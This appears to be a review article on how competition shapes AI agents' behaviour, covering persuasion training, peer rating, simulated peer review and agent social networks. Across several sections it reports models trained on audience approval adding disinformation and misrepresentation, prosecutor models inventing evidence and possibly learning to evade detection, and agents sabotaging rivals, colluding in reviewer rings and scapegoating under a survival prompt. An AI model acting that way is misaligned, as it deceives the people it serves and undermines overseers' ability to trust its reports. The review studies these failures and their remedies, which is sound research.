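*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) reports that ranking for variety can reduce copying, and analyses which rankers of this kind have an equilibrium. Without an equilibrium, rewarding difference could replace copying with endless rewriting.

Encouraging variety may also have drawbacks. When the CSP prompt instructed Llama not to copy, more distinct documents survived, but judges rated them slightly lower for quality and relevance in most rounds. A ranker that penalises similarity could push down a good answer for resembling another good one.

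### Moloch's Bargain

Copying is safe for an author that doesn't know what its audience wants, but if the author can learn from the audience's choices, it may find that invention works better. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, the paper whose sales experiment was described earlier. The title refers to a metaphor for competition in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up.

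The experiment covered three markets: sales, elections and social media. The models wrote pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and posts about CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each market had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models had instructions to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

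El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In every market, GPT-4o mini played twenty audience members, who chose between two messages from the same model. Their personas came from a dialogue dataset and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the method El and Zou call rejection fine-tuning, a model learns only from the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments.

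GPT-4o then checked the test messages for five kinds of misconduct. The table shows the percentage of messages with each kind, and how often each trained model beat its untrained version.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** contests won | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
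| Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Elections:** contests won | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populism | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| **Social media:** contests won | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

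El and Zou found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% increase in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains and the increases in misconduct are on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "7.5% more engagement" means the trained model won 57.5% of its contests. The increases in misconduct are relative to the untrained model's rate. The 188.6% increase is a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

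The sales and election pairs of figures also mix results from different training runs. Llama gained 6.3 points in sales with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback. In elections, the gain came from Llama, while Qwen showed the two increases in misconduct. Only the social-media figures all come from one model, Qwen trained with text feedback.

### Limits of the evidence

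In the study, "disinformation" means only a number or quantitative claim that a message adds to its source. One trained model wrongly gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, but a correct figure from elsewhere would also count. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back". El and Zou compared the checker's labels with human labels on 100 messages and found good agreement for every measure except unsafe encouragement, where the checker missed some cases.

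Several of the increases are small enough to be chance. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. The reported margins of error reflect only repeated checks, not how much the results would vary with other products or another training run. Qwen's rise in social-media disinformation is much too large to be chance. The election results are more convincing together than separately, because both measures rose for both models under both methods.

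Wins and misconduct did not always increase together. Llama's social-media posts were one exception. Another was Qwen in sales, where it misrepresented more products after training but won almost no extra contests. El and Zou did not report results for a comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have separated the effect of the audience's preferences from that of further training on the model's own text.

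The size of the harm depended heavily on which simulated audience was judging. When the experiment was repeated with a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism rose by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Qwen's 188.6% increase in social-media disinformation shrank to 77.4%, and with rejection fine-tuning it became a 12% decrease.

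The test with people covered only Llama's sales pitches. The participants never used the products, so they could not punish a false claim by complaining or returning the product, as real customers can. The study also had no rival sellers that adapted to one another, because each model competed against its own drafts for a fixed audience. The results show what a model can learn from audience approval, but the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about is an extrapolation.

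### Later evidence on persuasion

No exact replication of El and Zou's work seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest test is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), in which Wei, Desai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutors were rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so fabrications were easier to identify than in El and Zou's markets.

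The effect was much larger when the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction. The smaller model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial contained at least one, compared with 73% when the juror started undecided. The trained models also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

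Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than lies, since training also made the models worse at recognising invented evidence. After being taught to recognise it, the models did so almost perfectly but used about as many dishonest or coercive methods as before.

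A penalty in the reward worked better. Subtracting 0.3 for each type of misconduct cut the number of types per trial by more than half, but persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter. If only one seller adopted such a penalty, it could lose customers to its rivals. Instructions about acceptable methods helped at first, but their effect faded during training.

This study supports El and Zou's central concern, although it has one persuader instead of competing sellers. It also relies on small models and a simulated audience, and the same model played the juror and identified the misconduct. A prosecutor trained under the penalty could therefore have learned partly to avoid detection. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a larger model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. That test shows that the problem also occurs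 in larger models, but not that training on an audience's choices caused it.

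## Agents that rate their own rivals

The simulated buyers and jurors in the previous experiments had nothing to gain from their verdicts. A platform can also have agents rate one another's work, so that it doesn't need to find outside judges. But if well-rated agents get more customers, each rater has a reason to mark its rivals down (sabotage) or to trade high ratings with an ally (collusion).

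### Twelve models that grade one another

Mutual rating can be accurate when raters have nothing at stake. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and rated every answer from 1 to 10. Each model's score was its mean rating from the other eleven.

To check whether such scores reflect accuracy, the researchers repeated the procedure on two existing tests with known answers. The correlation between an agent's score and its accuracy was 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a mathematics test. On TruthfulQA, the agents' ratings of their own answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.54.

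The evidence is weaker for the questions the agents wrote themselves. One of the researchers graded 540 answers to these questions, and the grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the agents' ratings. The correlation is lower partly because this check compares ratings of single answers, which are less consistent than an agent's average over hundreds of answers.

Margalit and colleagues also varied the judging conditions. Showing the agents' names raised some scores and lowered others. One agent scored 0.39 points higher when its answer always came first than when the order was random. This may be position bias, but the fixed order always put the same agent first, so the effect could be specific to that agent's answers.

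Higher-scoring agents tended to give lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.69. Part of this correlation arises because self-ratings are excluded. The best agent therefore rates a slightly weaker set of answers than the others do, so its average rating would be lower even if all twelve agents applied the same standard. Correcting for how harshly each agent rated moved no agent more than two places in the ranking.

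These agents had no reason to manipulate the ranking, but they could have. Even with self-ratings excluded, an agent that took 3 points off every rating it gave would lower each rival's score by $3/11 \approx 0.27$ and leave its own unchanged.

### Debates that only one agent survives

In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debated over several rounds. Their prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would get nothing and "be removed from the platform". Another model rated each contribution for flattery, alarmist language, exaggerated claims about the agent's own work, and belittling of opponents. The table shows the average of the four ratings, where a higher number means more competitive behaviour.

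| Task | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | With fair judge | With peer votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions with one right answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | – |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The survival prompt had its largest effect on the two open-ended tasks, where agents have more room to win through style. It also lowered the factual accuracy of the essays from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 and made them drift off topic far more often.

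The fair judge was a model that did not compete but commented on the quality of each proposal after every round. It reduced competitive behaviour on all three tasks and raised the essays' accuracy to 0.36. However, the share of correct answers to the search questions fell from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

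A biased judge praised one chosen agent regardless of what that agent wrote. Alarmist and belittling language declined, but flattery increased sharply, especially from Gemini, Grok and Claude.

In the peer-vote version, the agents chose the worst proposal in each round by vote, and the loser left. Peer voting reduced competitive behaviour about as much as the fair judge did. The votes seem to have reflected quality to some extent, since o3 and Gemini won 88% of the essay debates and the results roughly matched a public leaderboard based on human preferences.

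The agents also used their votes against opponents. Another model rated their explanations for scapegoating, which means criticising an opponent to save oneself. Between the first and third rounds, the rating rose from 0.08 to 0.42 for essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 for proposals. The format may explain much of the increase. When four agents start and one leaves each round, only two take part in the third vote, and each can survive only by blaming the other.

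### Losing points to stay ahead

An agent that cares about its rank may accept a loss if its rival loses more. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight models for this. Each model chose one of four ways to allocate points to itself and a rival. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the rival had supposedly chosen. One set of options was:

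| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

The researchers gave mostly qualitative descriptions of how the models behaved across this and two similar sets:

| Model | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Became more aggressive when behind, and sometimes accepted losses to make its rival lose more |
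| Qwen 3 | In one conversation, switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its rival, giving up 4 points |
| GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Adjusted to the rival's choice, balancing their own points against their lead |
| Grok 3 mini | Put its own points first |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 | Always chose B from the options above, and justified it as good for both sides |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Reliably chose B, and justified it as fair |

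Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral cooperative but suspect that the ethical language of Claude and DeepSeek hides a wish to stay ahead. The choices don't support this distinction, because all three models favoured the same option. Option B gives the chooser 1 point less than option A and the rival 5 points less, reducing the total from 12 to 6. A model that maximised the joint result would choose A.

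Options C and D are a clearer sign of spite, since the chooser loses more points without increasing its lead over B. Llama and Qwen made such choices, but the descriptions do not give the frequency. The models were also small or older, and their prompt described the task as a competitive evaluation.

### A simulated conference

Scientific conferences ask authors to review one another's papers, and new rules give these reviewers more to gain from rating rivals low. In 2027, for example, the machine-learning conference ICLR will count only authors with accepted papers at major venues as qualified reviewers. A low rating can therefore prevent a rival from qualifying as a reviewer as well as from publishing a paper.

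In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 6,660 conferences with numerical agents, which calculate how to get the most papers accepted, and 90 with language-model agents. In the standard version, 500 numerical agents in five fields wrote and reviewed papers for 20 rounds. Four reviewers gave each paper a score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and the 27% of papers with the highest mean scores in each field were accepted. With honest reviewers, a second committee would have changed 27% of the decisions, close to the 23% in a real test at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

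Li and colleagues then allowed two kinds of dishonesty. A colluding reviewer gave an ally's paper a 10, and a saboteur scored a rival's paper two steps too low. Each dishonest review had a 1% chance of being audited, and an audit led to a two-round ban.

Suppose honest reviewers would give a paper 6, 6, 5 and 5, a mean of 5.5. If an ally replaces one 5 with a 10, the mean rises to 6.75. If a rival replaces one 6 with a 3, it falls to 4.75. The ally can lift a chosen paper above better ones. The rival can push a paper out, but its place goes to whichever paper is next in line.

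Collusion changes which papers are accepted. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, while sabotage changed 0.7%. Sabotage mainly makes scores less informative, because it lowers the scores of good and bad papers by amounts that have little to do with their quality. It reduced the correlation between scores and true quality by 0.20, compared with 0.002 for collusion.

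The comparison of correlations exaggerates the difference because it doesn't account for how common each kind of dishonesty was. A fifth of the agents belonged to rings of five, so random assignment gave only about 0.8% of all reviews to an ally of the author, but every reviewer had opportunities for sabotage.

Collusion also makes sabotage more worthwhile. Suppose sabotage frees a place that is equally likely to go to any of 100 rejected papers, and each agent wrote two of them. A lone saboteur has a 2% chance of benefiting, while a member of a ring of five has a 10% chance if it counts its allies' papers as its own. Both face the same risk of an audit.

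Letting past scores affect later rounds also encourages sabotage. When every agent could submit three papers a round, reviewers took 10% of their opportunities for sabotage, and the total quality of accepted papers fell by 1.5%. When an agent's past scores determined how many papers it could submit, reviewers took 61% of their opportunities, and total quality fell by 13.5%.

### The exposure index

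Collusion works only if an ally reviews the paper. Suppose an author has $m$ allies among the $A-1$ other reviewers in its field, and the conference draws $R$ reviewers at random. Each of the $R$ places goes to an ally with probability $m/(A-1)$, so the expected number of allies among the reviewers is

$$E = \frac{Rm}{A-1}$$

Li and colleagues call $E$ the exposure index. The chance of at least one ally cannot exceed the expected number of allies, so it is at most $E$. For a lower limit, consider the chance of having no ally. The first reviewer is not an ally with probability $1 - m/(A-1)$. Each later draw is less likely to avoid the allies, because the non-allies already drawn are no longer available. The chance of no ally is therefore at most $(1 - m/(A-1))^R$, which is at most $e^{-E}$. Together, these limits give

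$$1 - e^{-E} \leq P(\text{at least one ally}) \leq E$$

In a ring of 20, each member has $m = 19$ allies. With $R = 4$ and $A = 10{,}000$, $E = 76/9{,}999 = 0.0076$, and both limits on the share of the ring's papers with an allied reviewer round to 0.76%. In a field of 100, that share would be 58%. A larger pool therefore protects a conference that assigns reviewers at random.

Bidding removes this protection. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and allies can bid for one another's. If the conference grants each such bid with probability $\pi$ before it fills the remaining places, the chance of at least one ally is at least

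$$1 - (1-\pi)^m$$

whatever the size of the pool. With $\pi = 0.1$ and $m = 19$, this is $1 - 0.9^{19} = 0.865$. The table shows the share of a ring's papers that got in because of collusion when the pool had 10,000 reviewers.

| Assignment | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

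About 27% of papers would have been accepted anyway, so a figure of 71% means almost every paper from the larger ring succeeded. At that grant rate, an average of 5.7 allies would win a bid to review each paper, but each paper has only four reviewer places.

The AI conference AAAI reported signs that reviewers for its 2027 meeting had coordinated their bids for papers to review, according to *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). AAAI responded by preventing pairs of authors from reviewing each other's papers, but three authors can still collude if each reviews the next one's paper. In the paper's simulation with 140 language-model reviewers, coordinated bidding more than doubled how often colluders got the papers they wanted, and colluders scored those papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did. Colluders were hard to detect from their bids because they bid for papers that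 matched their expertise.

If collusion benefits the agents that collude, rings may grow until every agent is worse off. When Li and colleagues let numerical agents choose their own allies in fields of 100, each agent allied with about half the field, and the total quality of accepted papers fell by 35%. A limit of five allies per agent reduced the loss to 0.6%. But the limits they tested represent how many relationships a person can maintain, and software agents may have no such limit.

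### Sabotage by language-model reviewers

Li and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash for the 90 conferences with language models. In each conference, 50 agents in one field played for ten rounds. The conferences that allowed collusion started with two rings of five agents each. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged an outsider's paper when they had the chance, with every agent allowed the same number of submissions.

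| | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers outside rings | 12% | 13% |
| Ring members, told to count the whole ring's papers | 75% | 30% |
| Ring members, told to count only their own papers | 39% | 26% |

A ring that shares its gains has more reason for sabotage, which could explain the second row but not the third, where ring members had the same goal as everyone else. About 44% of the gap between members and outsiders remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. Numerical agents with the same goal showed no such gap.

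Li and colleagues attribute this to in-group bias. The prompt's wording may also be a reason. It told ring members that they belonged to "an informal alliance" and listed their allies' papers, which a model could interpret as a hint to act unfairly. Testing a neutral group, such as reviewers assigned the same colour, would help separate the two explanations.

The sabotage didn't reduce the total quality of the papers DeepSeek's conferences accepted. In the worlds with sabotage but no collusion, the total was 8% to 15% higher than with honest reviewers. One likely reason is that authors submitted more often in those worlds, and a conference that accepts a fixed share of submissions accepts more papers when it receives more. The simulation is therefore good evidence that language models will sabotage rivals, but the harm to overall quality comes from the numerical agents.

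### Assignment, trimming and hidden names

Purely random assignment gives some papers to reviewers who know little about them. The 2020 paper *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* presents algorithms that match reviewers to papers by expertise as closely as possible while limiting the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. The limit also makes it harder for a reviewer to target a rival's paper for sabotage.

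Such a limit works only when there are many potential reviewers. To keep a ring of 20 from reviewing more than 10% of its own papers, the chance of assigning any given reviewer to any given paper must stay below 0.55%. A paper that needs four reviewers must then have more than 700 candidate reviewers. For a ring of five, about 150 are enough.

A trimmed mean reduced a ring's advantage by 31% in pools of 50 reviewers. In the earlier example, an ally's 10 raises the ordinary mean from 5.5 to 6.75, but the trimmed mean is only 6 if the conference drops the highest and lowest scores. With two allies among the four reviewers, trimming can raise the score instead. Scores of 5, 6, 10 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 7.75 and a trimmed mean of 8. Trimming therefore works best alongside an assignment rule that keeps allies apart.

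Hiding names can reduce favouritism. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas and showed them conflicting answers from two peers. The agents accepted wrong answers more often from the peer whose persona resembled their own. Removing the persona descriptions nearly eliminated this difference. But hiding names doesn't stop members of a collusion ring from telling one another which papers are theirs, and a saboteur doesn't need to know who wrote a paper if every other author in the field is a rival.

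A platform can also rate the agents that do the reviewing. In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated reviewers with different habits, such as a careful expert and one who only skimmed. A chair, also a language model, ranked their reviews and decided which papers to accept. When the chair could see the reviewers' ratings, the share of correct decisions rose from 55% to 67%. The difference is about seven decisions out of 60, so it could be chance. When the reviewers could also see their own ratings, the share was 70%, but the chair rejected more good papers. The reviewers mostly changed their tone or how confident they sounded, without writing consistently better reviews.

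### Impartial selection

The remedies so far make manipulation harder or less effective. An impartial selection rule removes one motive for it, because the ratings an agent gives cannot affect its own chance of selection. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) points out that choosing the agent with the highest total is not impartial. For example, if A has 20 points and B has 21, including 3 from A, then A can win by lowering its rating of B to 1.

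The simplest impartial rule splits the agents at random into raters and candidates, and the candidate with the most nominations from raters wins. Raters cannot win and candidates' nominations don't count, so no agent can improve its own chances through its nominations. However, the best agent may be a rater. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) explains that the winner is guaranteed, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most-nominated agent. This is because that agent is a candidate half the time, and on average half its nominations come from raters. The guarantee improves when the top agent has more nominations, rising to 44% if it has ten.

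No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most-nominated agent. Suppose A and B are the only agents and nominate each other. At least one of them, say B, wins with probability at most one half. If B withdraws its nomination of A, B's chance of winning stays the same, because under an impartial rule an agent's own nominations cannot affect its chance. B is then the only agent with a nomination, but it still wins at most half the time. A rule without randomness does even worse. If it chooses A when both nominate each other, it must still choose A after B withdraws, although A then has no nominations.

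Fischer and Klimm found a rule that achieves this limit of one half. It considers the agents in random order and keeps a provisional winner. A later agent takes over if it has more nominations than the provisional winner from agents that have already lost. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) improves on this by using an outside prediction of the winner, such as one from a model that isn't a candidate. If each agent nominates exactly one other, the new rule puts the predicted winner last in the order. It then always selects an agent with the most nominations if the prediction is right, and one with at least half as many on average if it is wrong.

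The loss also shrinks when there are many places to fill, as at a conference. The organisers could split the authors at random into two halves, let each half review only the other's papers, and reserve half the places for each. A saboteur in the first half could then free a place only for someone in the second half. If one half happened to be stronger, some of its good papers would miss out. *PeerNomination* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) avoids such a split with a rule that may select slightly more or fewer agents than planned. The rule was more accurate than earlier impartial rules in the paper's tests.

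Impartial rules do not stop collusion. A ring with members in both halves can trade favours, because each member's ratings affect its allies' chances. An operator with Sybil identities can do the same alone. The rules also give raters no reason to be careful, since an agent's chances are the same whether it reads a paper closely or guesses.

Cembrano and colleagues mention proposals in which AI systems would vote on which of them are misaligned and should be destroyed. They argue that it would be naive to expect honest votes from systems whose survival depends on the result. An impartial rule would remove that conflict of interest, but the ring members in Li and colleagues' simulation sabotaged outsiders far more often than self-interest could explain. Margalit and colleagues suggest impartial rules as a next step if developers start training models to do well in peer rankings.

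## Votes, karma and popularity feeds on networks of agents

On a social network, any agent that reads a post can rate it, usually with an upvote or downvote. The site shows posts with more votes to more agents, which can then vote too. The ranking can go wrong even if no agent sabotages a rival, because the votes a post already has affect how many more it gets.

### How popularity feeds on itself

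An urn model shows how far apart the vote counts of two equally good posts can end up. Posts A and B start with one vote each. Each new reader votes for one of them, and the probability of choosing a post equals its share of the votes so far. This is like drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

Two posts, A and B, start with one vote each, and each reader votes for one of them with probability proportional to its current count. The first reader is equally likely to choose either post. If A gets that vote, it leads 2–1, so the second reader chooses A with probability 2/3. If A wins again, the third reader chooses it with probability 3/4. The first three readers all vote for the same post half of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if they ignored the counts.

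Any particular order of $a$ new votes for A and $b$ for B has probability $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$. Multiplying by the number of possible orders gives the probability of the final split:

$$\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}\times\frac{(a+b)!}{a!\,b!}=\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

After 98 new votes, every possible split of the 100 votes is equally likely, so A is as likely to have 1 vote as 50 or 99. In 50 of the 99 possible splits, one post has at least 75 votes. If readers voted by coin toss instead, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in a million.

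A sorted feed can have a similar effect even if readers never see the counts, because of position bias. Suppose two posts compete, the one in first place gets 80% of new votes, and tied posts appear side by side. After the first vote, one post leads by 1. Its lead then grows with probability 0.8 and shrinks with probability 0.2, so the chance that it ever disappears is $0.2/0.8 = 25\%$. In the other 75% of cases, the post that got the first vote stays ahead permanently.

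A worse post can win in this way too. Say B is better, and would get 60% of the votes if the posts always appeared side by side. First place still multiplies a post's odds by four, so A gets 73% of the votes when it leads and B gets 86% when it leads. A takes the first vote 40% of the time and then keeps its lead for good with probability 0.625. B takes the first vote 60% of the time and later loses its lead with probability 1/6. If the lead disappears, the race starts again from a tie, so A's chance $w$ of ending up in front satisfies

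$$w = 0.4\,(0.625 + 0.375\,w) + 0.6\times\tfrac{1}{6}\,w$$

which gives $w = 1/3$. The worse post ends up permanently ahead a third of the time.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 randomised experiment with people in which a single early upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

Agents can also concentrate their attention without voting. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents discovered that a small public wiki accepted their edits, and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. A few pages drew large crowds, while most drew very few agents. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that a simple model, in which agents copy whatever they happen to see, reproduced this distribution.

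### Do agents follow visible votes?

The evidence on herding, where agents become alike by copying what is already popular, is mixed. The strongest evidence for it comes from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, which adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment with human listeners. Agents took turns choosing and evaluating items from a shared catalogue, and later agents saw how many recommendations each item had received. The researchers ran several separate populations with the same items, plus one in which agents saw no counts. They concluded that such populations are vulnerable to herding and to runaway cascades, in which an early lead keeps growing.

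*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) found almost no herding among simulated users of recommendation systems. The researchers kept the items and their order fixed but changed the ratings, popularity badges and tone of the comments. The measured herding effect ranged from −0.069 to 0.016 across eight settings. In seven of them, the users copied the tone of existing comments almost perfectly, so they had noticed what others thought. But the researchers set the popularity signals themselves, so an early choice could not build up into a larger lead as it could in the Music Lab design.

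How agents learn what others chose also affects herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment that told a model how many other agents had chosen each answer. When agents instead had to infer the others' views from a round-table discussion, herding fell sharply and sometimes vanished, so the paper treats the original result as an artefact of the method. That objection is fair if the aim is to imitate human conversation, but the original experiment is closer to what an agent sees on a feed, which displays counts.

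### Six repairs to a simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested proposed reforms on a social network they built with 500 users, all played by GPT-4o mini. The users' personas were based on a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost someone else's post or follow another user. The user's timeline showed five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

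Attention became very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. Users also sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of links between users of the same party. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, running each five times. The first four affected only the five posts from accounts a user did not follow.

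| Version | Most followers | Most reposts | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | 243 | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Much more equal attention, but a stronger link between partisanship and influence |
| Less popular posts favoured | 132 | 121 | Somewhat more equal attention |
| Posts from the other party favoured | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Constructive posts favoured | 168 | 180 | More links between parties, but slightly less equal attention overall |
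| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting, but little change in inequality |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Showing the newest posts first reduced inequality the most because exposure no longer depended on popularity. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. But extreme users gained influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest this happened because these users' posts stood out more among ordinary ones.

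Favouring constructive posts was the only change that clearly weakened the advantage of partisan users, but it had the opposite drawback of concentrating attention on the few posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning.

Hiding the counts had little effect, probably because popular posts still appeared more often. This fits the version of the urn model in which readers see only the order.

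Larooij and Törnberg's results show that these problems can arise without a complex recommendation algorithm. Their conclusion that the problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm is too strong, because half of each timeline in the original version came from a simple one that favoured popular posts. Considerable inequality also remained when the newest posts came first, and reposting can explain it. A repost shows the author to the reposter's followers, some of them then follow the author, and the author's next post starts with a larger audience.

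### Moving posts up the feed

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tested ways to get users to engage more with reliable news. They used 13,835 agents based on GPT-4o mini, with different ages, genders and levels of education. At each of 20 steps, an agent read a feed of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers randomly assigned each agent to one of five versions of the feed.

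| Feed | News engagements per step | News as share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Two added, under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving the same two posts to the top produced seven times as much engagement as leaving them in random places. This was largely an effect of position itself. With the unchanged feed, 70% of engagements went to the first three of the 40 posts, and the top post received the same attention whether or not it was news. An agent takes in the whole feed as one long text, and language models tend to treat the beginning of a long text differently from the middle. People scroll through a feed instead, so the size of the effect in agents may be a poor guide to its size in people.

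The researchers compared only the added posts with an experiment on humans, which changed people's YouTube feeds. For each percentage point of news added to the feed, the share of news in what people watched rose by 1.36 points. The corresponding rise in the share of news in the agents' engagement was 1.33 points with two extra posts and 1.11 with four. No comparable human experiment exists for moving news to the top or for the celebrity names.

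Both studies use agents as stand-ins for people, so their predictions about human networks need tests with humans. In Larooij and Törnberg's network, reposts changed what other agents saw next, but in the Twitter experiment the system drew each new feed at random, so an early advantage could not grow.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, which opened on 27 January 2026, is a social network for AI agents that act under their own names. Its design copies Reddit's. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment, follow one another, and vote posts and comments up or down. The feed can rank posts by votes. Each agent also has karma, a running total meant to reflect the approval its contributions have received.

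Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on its owner's computer. An owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions. The skill tells the agent to download a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it step by step. In a typical round, the agent checks the feed and may comment or post. Moltbook can therefore change the routine of nearly all its members by editing one file.

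*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made on the network between its opening and 6 October 2026. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 soon after the launch and later fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day. Meta has bought the site, according to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026).

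It is unclear how many people control the agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered in early February, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 Twitter accounts linked to agent profiles, almost all with exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those accounts had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could have opened many of them, and votes from separate accounts may not be independent opinions.

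### Votes and karma on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. Agents wrote far more than they voted, leaving 97.3% of the comments and 53.9% of the posts without an upvote. Downvotes on posts amounted to only 0.6% of upvotes, while on Reddit downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes.

The votes did little to discourage harmful content. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1. The researchers classified this material automatically, so some of the labels are wrong.

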